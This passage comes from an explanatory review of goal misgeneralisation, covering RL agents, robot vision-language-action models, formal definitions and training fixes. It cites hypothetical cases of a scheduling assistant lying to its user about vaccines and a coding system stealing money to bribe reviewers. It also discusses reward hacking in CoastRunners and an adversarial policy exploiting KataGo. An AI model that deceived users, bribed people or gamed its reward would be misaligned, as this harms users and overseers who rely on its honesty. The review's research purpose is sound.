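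They therefore built a simpler maze of 5 × 5 squares, with pure colours and objects that stayed visible. A training run took about 40 minutes of GPU time instead of 40 hours. They trained 100 agents to reach a yellow line, changing only the random seed, and then gave each a choice between a yellow gem and a line of another colour. Most agents strongly preferred the gem to a red line, as in the original experiment, though several had no preference. When the line was green, many agents chose the line, while others still chose the gem. Most agents reached an object about as efficiently as before, so the seed had changed their goal but not their skills.

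The explanation seems to lie in how computers store colour. An image consists of three grids of numbers, one each for red, green and blue, and pure yellow is full red plus full green. An agent can therefore find a yellow line using only the red grid or only the green one. If it uses the red grid, a green line doesn't show up, so it goes to the yellow gem. If it uses the green grid, both objects show up, and agents of this kind seem to have gone to the line. One agent's apparent preference for shape and another's for colour could come from an arbitrary choice between two grids.

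Further tests partly supported this. The original background textures contained unequal amounts of the three colours, and when Ramanauskas and Şimşek replaced them with plain black, the results for red and green lines became much more alike. Given a choice between a red line and a green line, agents split about evenly. An agent's preference between the two explained 56% of the variation in how it chose between a red line and a yellow gem. But agents trained on a red line against black had only one grid to use, and they also split about evenly between a yellow line and a red gem. The researchers could not explain that result.

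In CoinRun, all ten seeds led to the same proxy, perhaps because running right is much easier to learn than anything else. When an agent has two equally good ways to detect yellow, the seed could determine which one it learns. Ten seeds are also too few to find rare outcomes. Ramanauskas and Şimşek trained 512 agents to reach a white line, and only one strongly preferred a white gem to a yellow line while remaining highly capable. If one seed in 512 produces such an agent, ten runs have about a 2% chance of including one.

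Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, trained agents to find objects with 12 combinations of shape and colour. Shape generally influenced the agents' later choices more than colour did. When the researchers retrained copies of the agents on a second object, preferences from the first stage persisted, even for features that the new goal lacked. An agent's behaviour in a new maze could therefore depend on a goal that its latest training never rewarded. The study used one seed per agent, so it can't separate the effect of a particular goal from chance variation between training runs, although the pattern held across many combinations.

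### Robots that follow the scene

Robots have a similar problem. A *vision-language-action model* takes camera images and an instruction in words, and outputs movements for a robot arm. Engineers usually start with a model that already handles images and text, then train it on recorded demonstrations. If every demonstration of a task has the same background or camera angle, the model can use that to work out what to do, without using the instruction.

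Gerigk, Aspuru-Takata and colleagues (2026), in *When Listening Becomes Easier*, measured how often this happens. They trained models on two tasks, A and B, each paired with its own visual cue. In one simulation, the robot had to move a block to the left or the right, and the background was brown for left and white for right. At test, they crossed the pairs, giving the instruction for A with the cue for B and the instruction for B with the cue for A. Every crossed episode is a distinguishing situation, and the *shortcut rate* is

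(episodes in which the robot attempts the cue's task) / (all crossed episodes).

The researchers identified each attempt by where the robot first tried to grasp something, or which arm it used. A robot that reaches for the wrong bowl and drops it still counts as taking the shortcut. An episode can't be both a success and a shortcut, but it can be neither. The last column of the table gives the share of episodes that were neither.

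| Task and cue | Model | Success, familiar pairs | Success, crossed pairs | Shortcut rate | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated bowl, camera angle | π0 | 70% | 0% | 99% | 1% |
| Simulated bowl, camera angle | SmolVLA | 62% | 10% | 0% | 90% |
| Simulated block, background | π0 | 94% | 0% | 100% | 0% |
| Simulated block, background | SmolVLA | 98% | 5% | 0% | 95% |
| Simulated block, background | SmolVLA-V1 | 90% | 0% | 100% | 0% |
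| Real cup, cup colour | SmolVLA-V1 | 95% | 57.5% | 17.5% | 25% |
| Real cup, cup colour and towel | SmolVLA-V1 | 100% | 0% | 100% | 0% |

On the block task, π0 and SmolVLA both did well on familiar pairs and almost always failed on crossed ones. They failed in different ways, which success rates alone do not show. π0 carried out the wrong task every time, whereas SmolVLA never attempted the wrong task and usually failed in some other way. A low shortcut rate therefore does not mean that a model follows instructions.

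SmolVLA-V1 is SmolVLA built on a different image-and-text model. This change raised the shortcut rate on the block task from 0% to 100% with the same demonstrations, so the training data alone did not determine the result. The result also depended on the cue. On a real robot, where a purple cup meant "left" and a green one "right", SmolVLA-V1 usually followed the instruction. When the researchers also put a blue towel in the background of every purple-cup demonstration, SmolVLA-V1 followed the cues in all 40 crossed trials. The real-robot figures come from one trained network per condition, while the simulated ones are averages over three seeds.

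Gerigk and colleagues blocked parts of the networks one at a time and found that visual information pushed the planned action towards the cue in early layers. In SmolVLA, later layers used the instruction to correct this, but the correction was weak or even reversed in models prone to the shortcut. *Encoded but Not in Control* (Jiang, Cao and colleagues, 2026) similarly found that changing the instruction while keeping the scene fixed altered the models' intermediate predictions but contributed only weakly to the final action.

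In the closest parallel to the moved coin, Zhang, Li and colleagues (*Seeing Is Not Reaching*, 2026) tested six models on simulated scenes in which the requested object had swapped places with another. Five closed the gripper almost exclusively where the object had been in training. The sixth, π0.5, usually did the same but reached the moved object in 42 of 200 episodes.

This could mean that the models ignored the instruction and repeated what they had learned to do in that scene. Zhang and colleagues tested this by keeping the scene the same but asking for a different object in it. Three models went to the old target's location, as that explanation predicts. The other three, including π0.5, mostly went to where the newly requested object had been in its own training scenes, so they were using the object's name to choose a location.

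Inside π0.5, the object's name also helped locate it in the current image. The instruction influenced the action by two routes, one through the image and one directly. Excluding grasps that a shortcut could explain, the unmodified model reached the moved object in 29 of 200 episodes. Blocking the route through the image cut this to zero, and blocking the direct route raised it to 64. In the original scenes, the model reached its target in 199 of 200 episodes with the direct route blocked, because the object was still where it had been in training.

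## An agent that followed the wrong guide: wrong goal or missing capability?

The CoinRun agent kept its skills and used them to run past the coin. In other cases it is harder to tell whether a model has the wrong goal or has lost an ability, and researchers have proposed formal definitions to separate the two. Shah and colleagues illustrate their definition with an agent that failed in one way or the other, depending on what they changed.

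### Five spheres and a guide

The agent moves through a simulated three-dimensional world with obstacles and five coloured spheres. It has to visit the spheres in an order the program picks at random at the start of each episode. It gains reward for visiting the correct next sphere and loses reward for visiting a wrong one, and its observations include the rewards it has just received.

In training, the world sometimes contained a bot that visited the spheres in the correct order and disappeared at a random moment. The agent learned to follow the bot and remember the order after it had gone, which was easier than finding the order by trial and error. The agent's reward depended only on its own visits, although a side task trained it to predict the bot's position.

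When Shah and colleagues flipped the agent's view upside down, it got stuck near the top of the map and did nothing coherent. In another test they left the view alone and replaced the bot with an "anti-expert" that always went to a wrong sphere next. The agent skilfully followed it around the obstacles from one wrong sphere to another, collecting penalties. Ideally it would have noticed the first penalty, left the bot and started exploring. It had the information to do so, but no bot in training had ever been wrong. Nobody designed the agent to fail like this, since another team had built it to study how agents learn from one another.

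Following the anti-expert scored far worse than moving at random, which usually earns a total of 0 or 1. The reason is easier to see if the score is written as

(number of visits) × (average reward per visit).

An agent that follows the anti-expert scores so low because it is good at reaching spheres. Suppose a correct visit earns one point and a wrong visit loses one. An agent that guesses the next sphere on each of 20 visits will be right about a quarter of the time and score about −10. An agent that follows the anti-expert for 20 visits is wrong every time and scores −20. An agent that can no longer find its way around makes few visits, so its score stays near zero.

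### Two definitions

The definition by Shah and colleagues rests on two simpler ones. A model is *capable* of a task in some setting if people can quickly tune it to do the task well there, compared with training a model from scratch. Tuning can mean rewording a prompt, or *fine-tuning*, which is further training on a small dataset. A model's behaviour is *consistent with a goal* if it already does the corresponding task well in that setting, without tuning. Goal misgeneralisation occurs when the training feedback was correct and, in the new setting:

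1. the model has the capabilities that the intended goal requires,
2. its behaviour is not consistent with the intended goal, and
3. its behaviour is consistent with some other goal.

If the first condition is not met, the model has a capability failure. None of the conditions requires the model to represent a goal internally or to want anything.

The simplest example is a program that books flights for a customer, Alice, after watching her choose. It scores each flight with a weighted sum of three features: its price, its number of stops and whether any part of it is at night. Alice's true weights are −1, −5 and −3, but the program learned 1, −5 and 2.

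| Flight (price in arbitrary units) | Score with Alice's weights | Score with the learned weights |
|---|---|---|
| Non-stop, at night, price 7 | −10 | 9 |
| One stop, at night, price 4 | −12 | 1 |
| One stop, by day, price 8 | −13 | 3 |

Both sets of weights rank the non-stop flight first, as Alice did, so her choice is consistent with either set. But when offered several non-stop flights, the program will pick an expensive one at night. Changing the weights would correct this, so the program is capable of booking what Alice wants but has misgeneralised her goal. If she wanted the fewest daytime flights, the program would lack a capability, because it doesn't record that number and no change to the weights would help.

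A neural network has too many weights for anyone to correct by hand, so we can only find out by experiment whether quick tuning works. Shah and colleagues report no such experiment on the spheres agent and rely instead on the navigation skills it visibly kept.

Langosco and colleagues define goal misgeneralisation without any tuning, by comparing two explanations of what a model did. One explanation is that it was an *agent* pursuing some reward R. The other is that it was a *device* d, a fixed rule that gives an action for each observation. For a path τ through the environment, they calculate

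p_agent(τ) = Σ over R of p(τ | R) · η(R)

p_device(τ) = Σ over d of p(τ | d) · η(d)

Here p(τ | R) is the probability that an agent pursuing R would take path τ, and η(R) is the prior probability of R. The second line is the same calculation for devices. A model misgeneralises its goal if it earns little reward in the new setting and p_agent is greater than p_device on average over its paths. The probability that it was pursuing a particular R is then proportional to p(τ | R) · η(R).

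The researchers tried this on a 20 × 20 grid, using paths they generated to imitate four kinds of behaviour. The possible goals were the squares an agent could reach, and a device could react only to what was directly ahead of it. Lower numbers in the table's middle columns mean more probable paths.

| Behaviour | −log p_agent | −log p_device | Probability of an agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reaches the goal where it was in training | 5.7 | 20.8 | 0.9999 |
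| Goes to the old location after the goal has moved | 14.1 | 30 | 0.9999 |
| Moves at random until it meets a memorised route | 72 | 69 | 0.0674 |
| Reaches the goal wherever it is | 10.5 | 30.5 | 0.9999 |

The gap of 15.9 in the second row means the path is about eight million times more probable for an agent than for a device. The paths in the second and fourth rows both look like an agent's, and only the low reward in the second shows that the goal was wrong. Langosco and colleagues acknowledge that sensible prior probabilities for goals are hard to choose, and that the calculation quickly becomes impractical in larger environments.

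### Applying them to the spheres

With its view flipped, the spheres agent does not misgeneralise its goal under either definition. A fixed rule explains getting stuck at least as well as a goal does. A little retraining on flipped images might restore its skills, which would make it "capable" in the sense of Shah and colleagues, but it would still not be pursuing another goal. (Staying near the top of the map could count as one, which is presumably why they also require the other task to be non-trivial.)

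The anti-expert case is harder to classify. The goal of keeping up with the bot explains the agent's path well, and the agent's reward is low, so the case seems to meet Langosco and colleagues' definition. But the answer depends on what the devices can observe. "Turn towards the bot" is also a fixed rule, and if the devices included rules like that, with some way of avoiding obstacles, one of them might explain the path just as well. Nobody has done the calculation for this world.

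The definitions could also classify the agent's behaviour differently if it lacks the ability to do the intended task. Without a reliable guide, the agent has to try a sphere, connect the penalty to that choice and remember the result. An agent that learned mostly by following perfect guides may be bad at this. If teaching it to do so took almost as long as training a new agent, Shah and colleagues would call its behaviour a capability failure. Langosco and colleagues would still call it goal misgeneralisation, because they do not require the agent to be able to do the intended task.

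*The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Friedl, Ward and colleagues, 2026) also omits that requirement but sets a higher standard for skill. The agent must behave optimally for the training reward in every training situation. In the new situations, it must behave optimally for some other reward while doing very badly on the original one. Few real agents are optimal at anything, so the definition is mainly useful for proofs.

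### "What's 6?" and spare shields

Shah and colleagues found a similar failure in Gopher, a language model with 280 billion parameters. Their prompt included an instruction to give the answer once all the values were known, and ten worked examples of sums with two unknown letters, in which the computer asked for the value of each letter and then gave the answer. They tested the model on sums with zero to three unknowns. It handled sums with one or three unknowns correctly, but when asked to evaluate 6 + 2, it replied "What's 6?" and gave the total as 8 only after the user answered 6.

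The model could evidently do the sum, since the user's reply added no information. Its behaviour was consistent with asking at least one question before answering. Every example contained two questions, but the model had not simply learned to ask two, because it would then have asked too many when there was one unknown. The definition concerns only behaviour, so it covers this case even though some people would call it a habit and not a goal. The definition by Langosco and colleagues does not apply, because it requires a reward and the model was only continuing a prompt.

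The other test is a game on a 14 × 14 grid with monsters, shields and apples. The agent gains one point for each apple and loses one each time a monster attacks it, unless it is carrying a shield. In that case, the attack destroys both the monster and the shield. Shah and colleagues trained agents on games of 25 steps, during which monsters are almost always present and shields are valuable. In games of 200 steps, trained agents often destroyed all the monsters, which made further shields useless. The agents trained on 25-step games kept collecting shields anyway and ate fewer apples than agents trained on 200-step games. Agents trained on 100-step games, which include times without monsters, behaved almost exactly like those trained on 200-step games.

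Here the agent's own success caused the distribution shift. The agent never lost the intended ability, since it kept eating some apples. But it pursued neither apples nor shields single-mindedly, so a definition based on whether it does one task *well* doesn't clearly classify its behavior. Langosco and colleagues' method could in principle handle such a mixture if its list of possible rewards included one that gave, say, half a point for a shield.

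### When the reward itself is wrong

An agent can also pursue the wrong thing because its designers rewarded the wrong thing. OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016) describes an agent trained on CoastRunners, a boat-racing game that gives points for hitting targets along the route but none for progress round the course. The agent found a lagoon where it could circle and hit three targets each time they reappeared. Although it repeatedly caught fire and crashed into other boats, it scored on average 20% higher than human players. DeepMind (2020) explains that the points for targets had changed which strategy was best.

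The CoastRunners boat did very well on the reward its designers had written, whereas the spheres agent did very badly on the reward it was given. Langosco and colleagues use this difference to tell the two problems apart. Shah and colleagues distinguish three objectives: the one the designers want, the one they build into the training, and the one the system's behaviour reveals. In CoastRunners, the reward differed from what the designers wanted, whereas with the spheres the reward matched what they wanted but the agent's behaviour did not match the reward.

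The remedies differ too. The boat needs a better reward, because more training with the same points would only make it better at circling. The spheres agent needs training with some unreliable guides, as the team that built it suggested.

A system can have both problems, as *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) points out, and sometimes nobody can tell which it has. InstructGPT, a language model that OpenAI trained to be helpful, truthful and harmless, gave detailed advice on stealing from a grocery store. Perhaps people had rated its answers to mostly innocent questions, and the model learned to be informative even when a question was harmful. But the raters had instructions to put helpfulness first, so they might have preferred the harmful answer, in which case the feedback was at fault. One of InstructGPT's developers guessed that the ratings for such answers were noisy,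 and Shah and colleagues leave the question open. The *International AI Safety Report* (January 2025) found little evidence that goal misgeneralisation was a major cause of misalignment in general-purpose systems, though it might explain why users can manipulate them.

### Better prediction, worse results

The distinction matters partly because an improvement that fixes one failure can make the other worse. Ngo, Chan and Mindermann (2022), in *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective*, consider an agent that plans with two learned models. One predicts what state will follow each action, and the other predicts how much reward each state will bring. Better state predictions usually make the agent more competent, but if its reward model is systematically wrong, they also make it better at reaching the wrong states.

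Suppose an agent makes ten attempts to reach a target and succeeds with probability *q* each time. Its expected score is 10*q* if reaching the target earns a point and −10*q* if it loses a point. Raising *q* from 0.5 to 0.9 improves the first score from 5 to 9 and worsens the second from −5 to −9. The second case applies only if the reward model stays wrong while the other model improves, but the same extra training could correct both.

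Shah and colleagues illustrate the danger with hypothetical cases. In one, a scheduling assistant trained before the COVID-19 pandemic has learned to book restaurants instead of arranging meetings the way its user prefers. When the user asks for a video call, a simple program might just book the wrong thing, but this more capable assistant talks the user out of the call by claiming that vaccinated people can't catch the virus. In a more extreme case, a programming system whose goal is to get people to approve its code steals money to bribe them. Shah and colleagues consider the details of this case implausible but know of no technical reason that rules out such a catastrophe.

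Langosco and colleagues likewise argue that a capable agent with the wrong goal can cause arbitrarily bad outcomes, while an incompetent one only causes accidents. The two agents differ in how much harm they can cause, but an accident with dangerous machinery can still be very serious.

### Several goals, one behaviour

Hadshar (2023), in *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI*, objects that the known examples cannot establish which goal a system has learned, or whether it has one, because researchers see only its behaviour. The spheres agent may have learned to stay close to the bot or to visit whatever spheres the bot visits. These two goals would lead to different behaviour if the bot wandered away from the spheres, but nobody has reported such a test.

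Friedl and colleagues prove a general result about this problem. Suppose two rewards have the same best strategies in every training situation but very different ones elsewhere. If a training method could produce any agent that performs perfectly in training, it may produce one that pursues the unintended reward. The proof does not establish how likely this is, and real training methods are more likely to produce some solutions than others.

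However, a failure can be called goal misgeneralisation without knowing the exact goal, as long as some other goal fits the behaviour and the intended one doesn't. Experiments can then narrow the possibilities, as one did with a wall that CoinRun agents could pass through. Researchers can also sometimes look inside the network, as they did with the maze agent that tracked its cheese. The objection matters more for prediction, because predicting what the spheres agent will do in a third kind of world requires knowing which goal it learned.

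### How much tuning is allowed?

Almost any network can learn almost any task with enough training, so calling a model "capable" means little without a limit on how much tuning is allowed. Shah and colleagues call their definition provisional, and Harding and Sharadin, in *What is it for a Machine Learning Model to Have a Capability?*, point out that people evaluate models' capabilities without having examined what a capability is. *The Master Key Hypothesis* (2026) uses a stricter standard. It calls a capability *latent* if prompting, or steering the model's internal activity, can bring it out, and *absent* if the model needs explicit training. A model that needs a few hundred fine-tuning examples might be capable by Shah and colleagues' definition but not by this one.

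Another game from Shah and colleagues illustrates the difficulty. An agent earns a point for each tree it chops on a grid that holds up to ten trees. New trees grow more slowly when fewer remain. The chance of a new tree at each step is about 22% with five trees left, about 9% with one, and one in a million with none. The agent learned as it played, became good at chopping, and destroyed all the trees in most of its 256 copies of the world. It learned to leave some standing only after a long period with almost no reward.

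Shah and colleagues say that the agent had learned to chop trees as fast as possible instead of sustainably. But it may not yet have been able to chop sustainably, and its long recovery seems to support that. However, the agent could learn almost nothing in a world without trees, so the delay is weak evidence of how quickly it could have learned from better examples.

It makes sense to treat capability as a matter of degree and report how much tuning a model needed compared with training one from scratch. Most people would say the model had the capability if it needed 1% as much training, but not if it needed 90%.

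*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) uses a test that needs no tuning. The researchers check that an agent still scores well on ordinary levels, then measure how well it does at the proxy goal on levels where the proxy and intended goals conflict. Their agents did well on both measures in the cases they called goal misgeneralisation. This rules out a general collapse of skill, but it doesn't establish that the agents could have achieved the intended goal.

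Choosing a good goal may itself depend on skill. *Brain-Inspired Planning for Better Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) makes this point about agents that set their own targets. An agent that is bad at judging whether a target is reachable will choose bad targets, so correcting its judgement reduces both kinds of failure. The spheres agent may similarly have followed the anti-expert because it was bad at recognising an unreliable guide. If so, naming the missing skill is more informative than insisting that the failure was either a wrong goal or a missing capability.

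### Classifiers

In a game, knowing how the world works is different from knowing what earns points, but a classifier has no such division because its whole task is to produce the right label. Shah and colleagues count several image classifiers as cases of goal misgeneralisation, including one that judged skin lesions partly by whether a ruler was in the picture and another that told wolves from huskies by the snow. For each, they list the capability as detecting features in images.

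Hadshar replies that a classifier that learned to look for rulers also fails to predict cancer, so the wrong goal and the missing capability are the same failure. Langosco and colleagues agree that the two are hard to separate outside reinforcement learning.

Quick tuning can still partly distinguish a wrong goal from a missing capability. The Waterbirds errors that last-layer retraining corrected are closer to a wrong goal, because the network already contained the necessary information. The errors that remained look more like a missing capability.

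### The Go programs that misjudged a circle

In Go, players take turns placing stones, and a player captures a group of stones by filling every empty point next to it. The best programs are far stronger than any human. Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, trained an opponent to beat one of them, KataGo, using about 14% as much computing power as KataGo's training took. Human amateurs beat this opponent, but it won 97.3% of 1,000 games against KataGo at a superhuman setting, and 72% of 50 games when KataGo examined ten million positions per move.

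The adversary won by luring KataGo into forming a large ring of stones and then surrounding and capturing the ring. KataGo typically estimated its chance of winning at above 99% for most of the game, often until one move before the capture. One of the researchers, a strong Go player, learned the trick from the game records and won more than 90% of games against a top-ranked KataGo bot without computer help. The error was therefore highly systematic. But KataGo seems to have been trying to win throughout, as its designers intended, and to have lost because it misjudged the ring.

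Later attempts to fix the fault suggest that KataGo lacked a capability. Its developers added ring positions to its training, and it soon learned to beat the original opponent. In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) trained a new opponent that used a larger ring and won 56% of games against the May 2024 version, even when KataGo examined 65,536 positions per move. They also trained KataGo through nine rounds against successive new attacks. A fresh opponent, trained with less than 5% of the defended program's computing power, still won 81% of games when KataGo examined fewer positions per move. Changing the type of network didn't remove the weakness either.

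Tseng and colleagues conclude that the programs "fail to represent a feature" that human amateurs learn easily. In Shah and colleagues' terms, KataGo could be tuned fairly quickly to beat a particular opponent, but not to judge rings correctly in general.

The formal definition by Langosco and colleagues might wrongly count KataGo's failure as goal misgeneralisation, because KataGo gets a low reward when it loses and its moves look goal-directed. Their informal description avoids this by also requiring that the agent appear to pursue a different reward. KataGo probably does rely on a proxy, since Tseng and colleagues suspect that self-play taught it a way of judging groups that works on ordinary shapes but fails on rings. However, it uses this faulty concept of a safe group to pursue the right goal.

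A consistent error is therefore not enough to identify a wrong goal, which can also produce random errors. Several of the agents that Ramanauskas and Şimşek trained to reach a yellow line had no preference between a yellow gem and a red line. If the designers wanted the line, such an agent can reach either object but errs at random about which one to pursue. The table gives an example of each of the four combinations.

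| | Wrong goal | Missing capability |
|---|---|---|
| **Systematic error** | The spheres agent follows the anti-expert to one wrong sphere after another | KataGo misjudges large rings of its own stones |
| **Random error** | A maze agent goes to the gem on some attempts and the line on others | An imitated grid policy moves at random when it is off its memorised route |

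## Training methods that separate the goal from its proxy

Langosco and colleagues greatly reduced the CoinRun failure by moving the coin in 2% of the training levels, but they already knew that the coin's position was the problem. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* studies a training method that can find such levels without anyone naming the proxy. It needs a simulator that can produce the levels and a reward that is correct in them. Other methods are meant to require less, and usually rely on asking someone what the goal was.

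### An adversary that looks for regret

An agent's *policy*, written π, is the rule by which it chooses its actions. Its *return* on a level ℓ, written V(π, ℓ), is the total reward it can expect there, with later rewards counting for slightly less. Its *regret* is the gap between that return and the best possible one:

regret(π, ℓ) = (max over π′ of V(π′, ℓ)) − V(π, ℓ)

Suppose a mouse could earn a reward of 0.9 in a maze by going straight to the cheese. If it runs to an empty corner instead and earns 0.1, its regret is 0.8. If a wall seals off the cheese, no policy can earn any reward, so the regret is zero whatever the mouse does.

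Ordinary training draws levels from a fixed mix and looks for the policy with the highest average return. *Minimax regret* training adds an *adversary*, a program that keeps selecting the levels on which the current agent has the most regret. The aim is then to

minimise over π: max over ℓ of regret(π, ℓ).

A mouse that ignores the cheese has the most regret in mazes where the cheese is far from the corner, so the adversary gives it more of those until it learns to go to the cheese. Group DRO does something similar for image classifiers, but someone has to list the groups first. An adversary that looked for the lowest return instead of the highest regret could fill the training with unsolvable mazes, which teach the mouse nothing. The study shows that an agent trained that way can still learn the proxy.

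### The two theorems

The theorems cover a proxy that is nearly always right in training but often wrong in deployment, when the agent is later used. A level is distinguishing if an agent can pursue the proxy perfectly there and still fall more than C short of the best return, with returns running from 0 to 1. On all other levels, pursuing the proxy perfectly also earns the best return. Distinguishing levels make up a share α of the levels in training and a larger share β in deployment. Training never finds the exact optimum, so the study assumes that it stops within a small distance ε of it.

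- **Theorem 1.** If α ≤ ε, ordinary training can end with a policy that pursues the proxy perfectly in deployment and falls more than βC short of the best return there.
- **Theorem 2.** Every policy whose highest regret is within ε of the lowest achievable value falls at most ε short of the best return in deployment.

Suppose that distinguishing levels make up 1% of training and 90% of deployment, that following the proxy loses more than 0.5 of the return on each of them, and that training stops within 0.02 of the optimal average return. A policy that always follows the proxy loses nothing on the other 99% of training levels and at most the full return of 1 on the distinguishing ones, so it loses at most 0.01 on average. Ordinary training may therefore stop at this policy, even though it loses an average of more than 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.45 in deployment.

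Minimax regret rules this policy out, because its regret is above 0.5 on some levels and the adversary would find them. The lowest achievable maximum regret is zero, since a policy that can see the whole level can act optimally on every level. A policy whose maximum regret is within 0.02 of zero has a regret of at most 0.02 on any mixture of levels, including the one in deployment.

Theorem 1 establishes only that the bad policy is possible. A policy that goes for the cheese would also satisfy ordinary training, and the theorem does not model the inductive bias that would favor one policy over the other. If the proxy policy's regret on distinguishing levels were only slightly more than 0.5, the policy would remain acceptable until those levels made up about 4% of training (0.02 / 0.5). Theorem 2 gives a guarantee only about a policy already found. If the agent cannot see the whole level,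 some regret is unavoidable, and the guaranteed limit on regret rises by that amount. If the adversary misses the worst levels, the limit rises in proportion to how far the adversary falls short.

### Mazes

The researchers tested both kinds of training in three maze games modelled on earlier ones. In the first, the cheese was usually in the top left corner. In the second, it was usually on a dish, which served as the proxy. The third was a version of keys and chests in which most training mazes had three keys and ten chests, and the test mazes had ten keys and three chests. They varied the share of distinguishing mazes in training and tested the agents only on distinguishing mazes.

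To produce the intended behaviour, ordinary training needed about 10% of its mazes to distinguish the goal from its proxy in the first and third games, and about 1% in the second. The 2% that worked in CoinRun therefore can't be assumed to be enough in other games.

The researchers tried two adversaries. The simpler one samples mazes from the ordinary mix, estimates the agent's regret in each, and stores those with the highest estimates for reuse. The other, called ACCEL, also makes small random changes to the stored mazes. In the first game, both adversaries produced the intended behaviour when 1% of the mazes were distinguishing, a share at which ordinary training failed. As long as it had exact regret values, ACCEL avoided the failure in all three games at every nonzero share the researchers tried, down to one maze in 100,000.

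Such rare mazes can matter because the adversary reuses them. At that rate, a run of a million mazes would include about ten distinguishing ones. Ordinary training would use each of them once, while an adversary can store them and replay them throughout the run. When there are no distinguishing mazes, an adversary that only stores mazes has none to replay. ACCEL could still prevent the failure, but only when the researchers allowed its changes to turn an ordinary maze into a distinguishing one.

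In a small maze, a standard algorithm can find the best route, so regret can be calculated exactly. Elsewhere, the adversary has to estimate it. The study's estimate subtracts the agent's current average return on a level from the highest return it has ever had there. Suppose the best possible return is 1, but the agent's highest and current average returns are both 0.4. The estimated regret is zero and the true regret is 0.6, so the adversary ignores a level it should select. Something like this seems to have happened in keys and chests, where an agent is unlikely to get a high return on a distinguishing maze by luck. There, ACCEL with estimated regret did worse than ordinary training without an adversary.

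Mead, Lacerda and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Regret Approximation for Unsupervised Dynamic Environment Generation*, report that existing estimates of regret fail to identify challenging levels, especially in larger environments. They propose a new estimate that does better. Some researchers have stopped estimating regret. *Dreaming in Code for Curriculum Learning in Open-Ended Worlds* (2026), for example, selects levels by *learnability*, which favours levels that the agent solves sometimes but not reliably. This may be a poor way to expose a proxy. An agent that always runs past a coin on a high ledge never solves that level, so the level would have a low learnability score even though it is the level the agent needs to train on.

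### When the reward is missing

Minimax regret training assumes that once the adversary finds levels that distinguish the goal from its proxy, the designers can train the agent in them, for instance in a simulator. It also assumes that the reward is correct in those levels. Designers usually check a reward in familiar situations, and it may well be wrong in unfamiliar ones. The adversary would then select the levels where the agent's score under the wrong reward falls furthest below the best possible score, and training in those levels would teach the agent to pursue the wrong reward.

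Nait El Barj and Sautory (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning from LLM Feedback to Counteract Goal Misgeneralization*, tried to avoid the second assumption by using a language model as the judge. They trained an agent in mazes with the cheese in or near the top right corner and paused training two thirds of the way through. They gave OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo a sample of the agent's routes and asked how this training might fail to teach the right goal. In 80% of the queries, it pointed out that the training did not separate the cheese from its location.

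The researchers next ran the agent in mazes with the cheese in random places, without using the game's reward. GPT-4 Turbo judged which run was better in each of 1,800 pairs. Its answers slightly favored whichever run came second, so the researchers presented each pair in both orders and averaged the answers. They trained a new reward model on these judgements and used it for the rest of the agent's training, which took place in the original mazes.

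The agent then did better in new mazes for seven sizes of the region where the cheese could appear. It did not improve when the cheese was effectively always at the corner, because the old and new rewards then favoured the same behaviour in every situation in the original mazes. The method still needed new mazes to collect the judgements, so it relaxes the second assumption more than the first.

Correcting an agent partway through its training could also strengthen the proxy. Brown and Young trained agents to seek one object and then another. They found that a feature shared by both objects became more important to the agents, while the second object's other feature became much less important than it would otherwise have been. Similarly, an agent that has learned to go to the corner might rely on the corner even more, and learn less about the cheese, if the corner is still usually right during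 further training. The order of the two stages also changed the agents' final preferences, which is a reason to include situations that distinguish the goal from the proxy from the start.

### Asking a mentor

If nobody can produce the distinguishing situations before the agent is in use, the agent could ask for help when it meets one. Trinh, Nguyen and colleagues (2024) tested this in CoinRun in their paper *Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor*. They trained one agent with the coin at the far right and used a second agent, trained with the coin in random places, as its mentor. When the first agent asked for help, the mentor chose its next move.

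At each step, the agent calculates a probability for every possible move. The researchers tried five rules for when to ask for help, each based on a sign of uncertainty in those probabilities, such as a low probability for the most likely move. They set the thresholds using the agent's behaviour in familiar levels, then tested it in 1,000 new ones. With each of the five rules, the agent reached the coin more often than it did without help, even when it rarely asked. No rule was clearly better than the others.

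However, the agent asked for help mostly at the right-hand wall, after it had passed the coin, and rarely when it reached the coin itself. This is natural when the error is systematic. The rule "run right" prescribes a clear action whether or not there is a coin overhead, so an agent that follows it has little reason to be uncertain until it reaches the wall and the level doesn't end. Similarly, KataGo's estimates of its chances of winning often stayed high until it was about to lose its ring of stones.

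Trinh and colleagues then used an anomaly detector, a program that learns what familiar inputs look like and gives unusual ones a high score. It was barely better than the first five rules when applied to the images on the screen, perhaps because a coin takes up so few pixels, but clearly better when applied to the agent's internal features. Asking at random, with the same probability at every step, also did significantly better than the five rules and about as well as the anomaly detector. Random requests are spread over the whole level, so some come before the agent has passed the coin.

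To find out how much better the timing could be, the researchers trained two more programs to decide when the agent should ask. They trained both on the test levels themselves, which would be impossible in real use. Both did far better than any other method, and even better than the mentor playing alone. The table shows how often each one had the agent ask.

| What the program received | Asked when the coin was on screen | Asked when it was not |
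|---|---|---|
| The image on the screen | 11.4% of the time | 0% |
| The agent's internal features | 6.1% of the time | 13.4% |

The first program had learned to ask about the coin, while the second tended to ask near ledges, where a coin often was, even when there was no coin. Trinh and colleagues suggest that the agent's internal features do not represent the coin at all, in which case no rule based on those features could detect that the coin had moved.

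That evidence is indirect, because the second program may have relied on ledges only because they were easier to use than a faint trace of the coin, and it used features only from the agent's second-to-last layer. In Waterbirds, networks lost much of their usable information about the bird in the later layers, so an earlier layer of the CoinRun agent might still encode the coin. The maze agent that Mini and colleagues examined did track the cheese, but the cheese had moved around within a small region during training, so locating it was useful.

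The study also compared methods at equal rates of asking for help and didn't account for the mentor's time, so it doesn't establish how much help would be worthwhile. The mentor had the intended goal only because the researchers could train it in levels that the first agent was not supposed to have seen. In real use, a person would have to replace the mentor and might not be able to answer before the agent's next move.

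### Several candidates and a question

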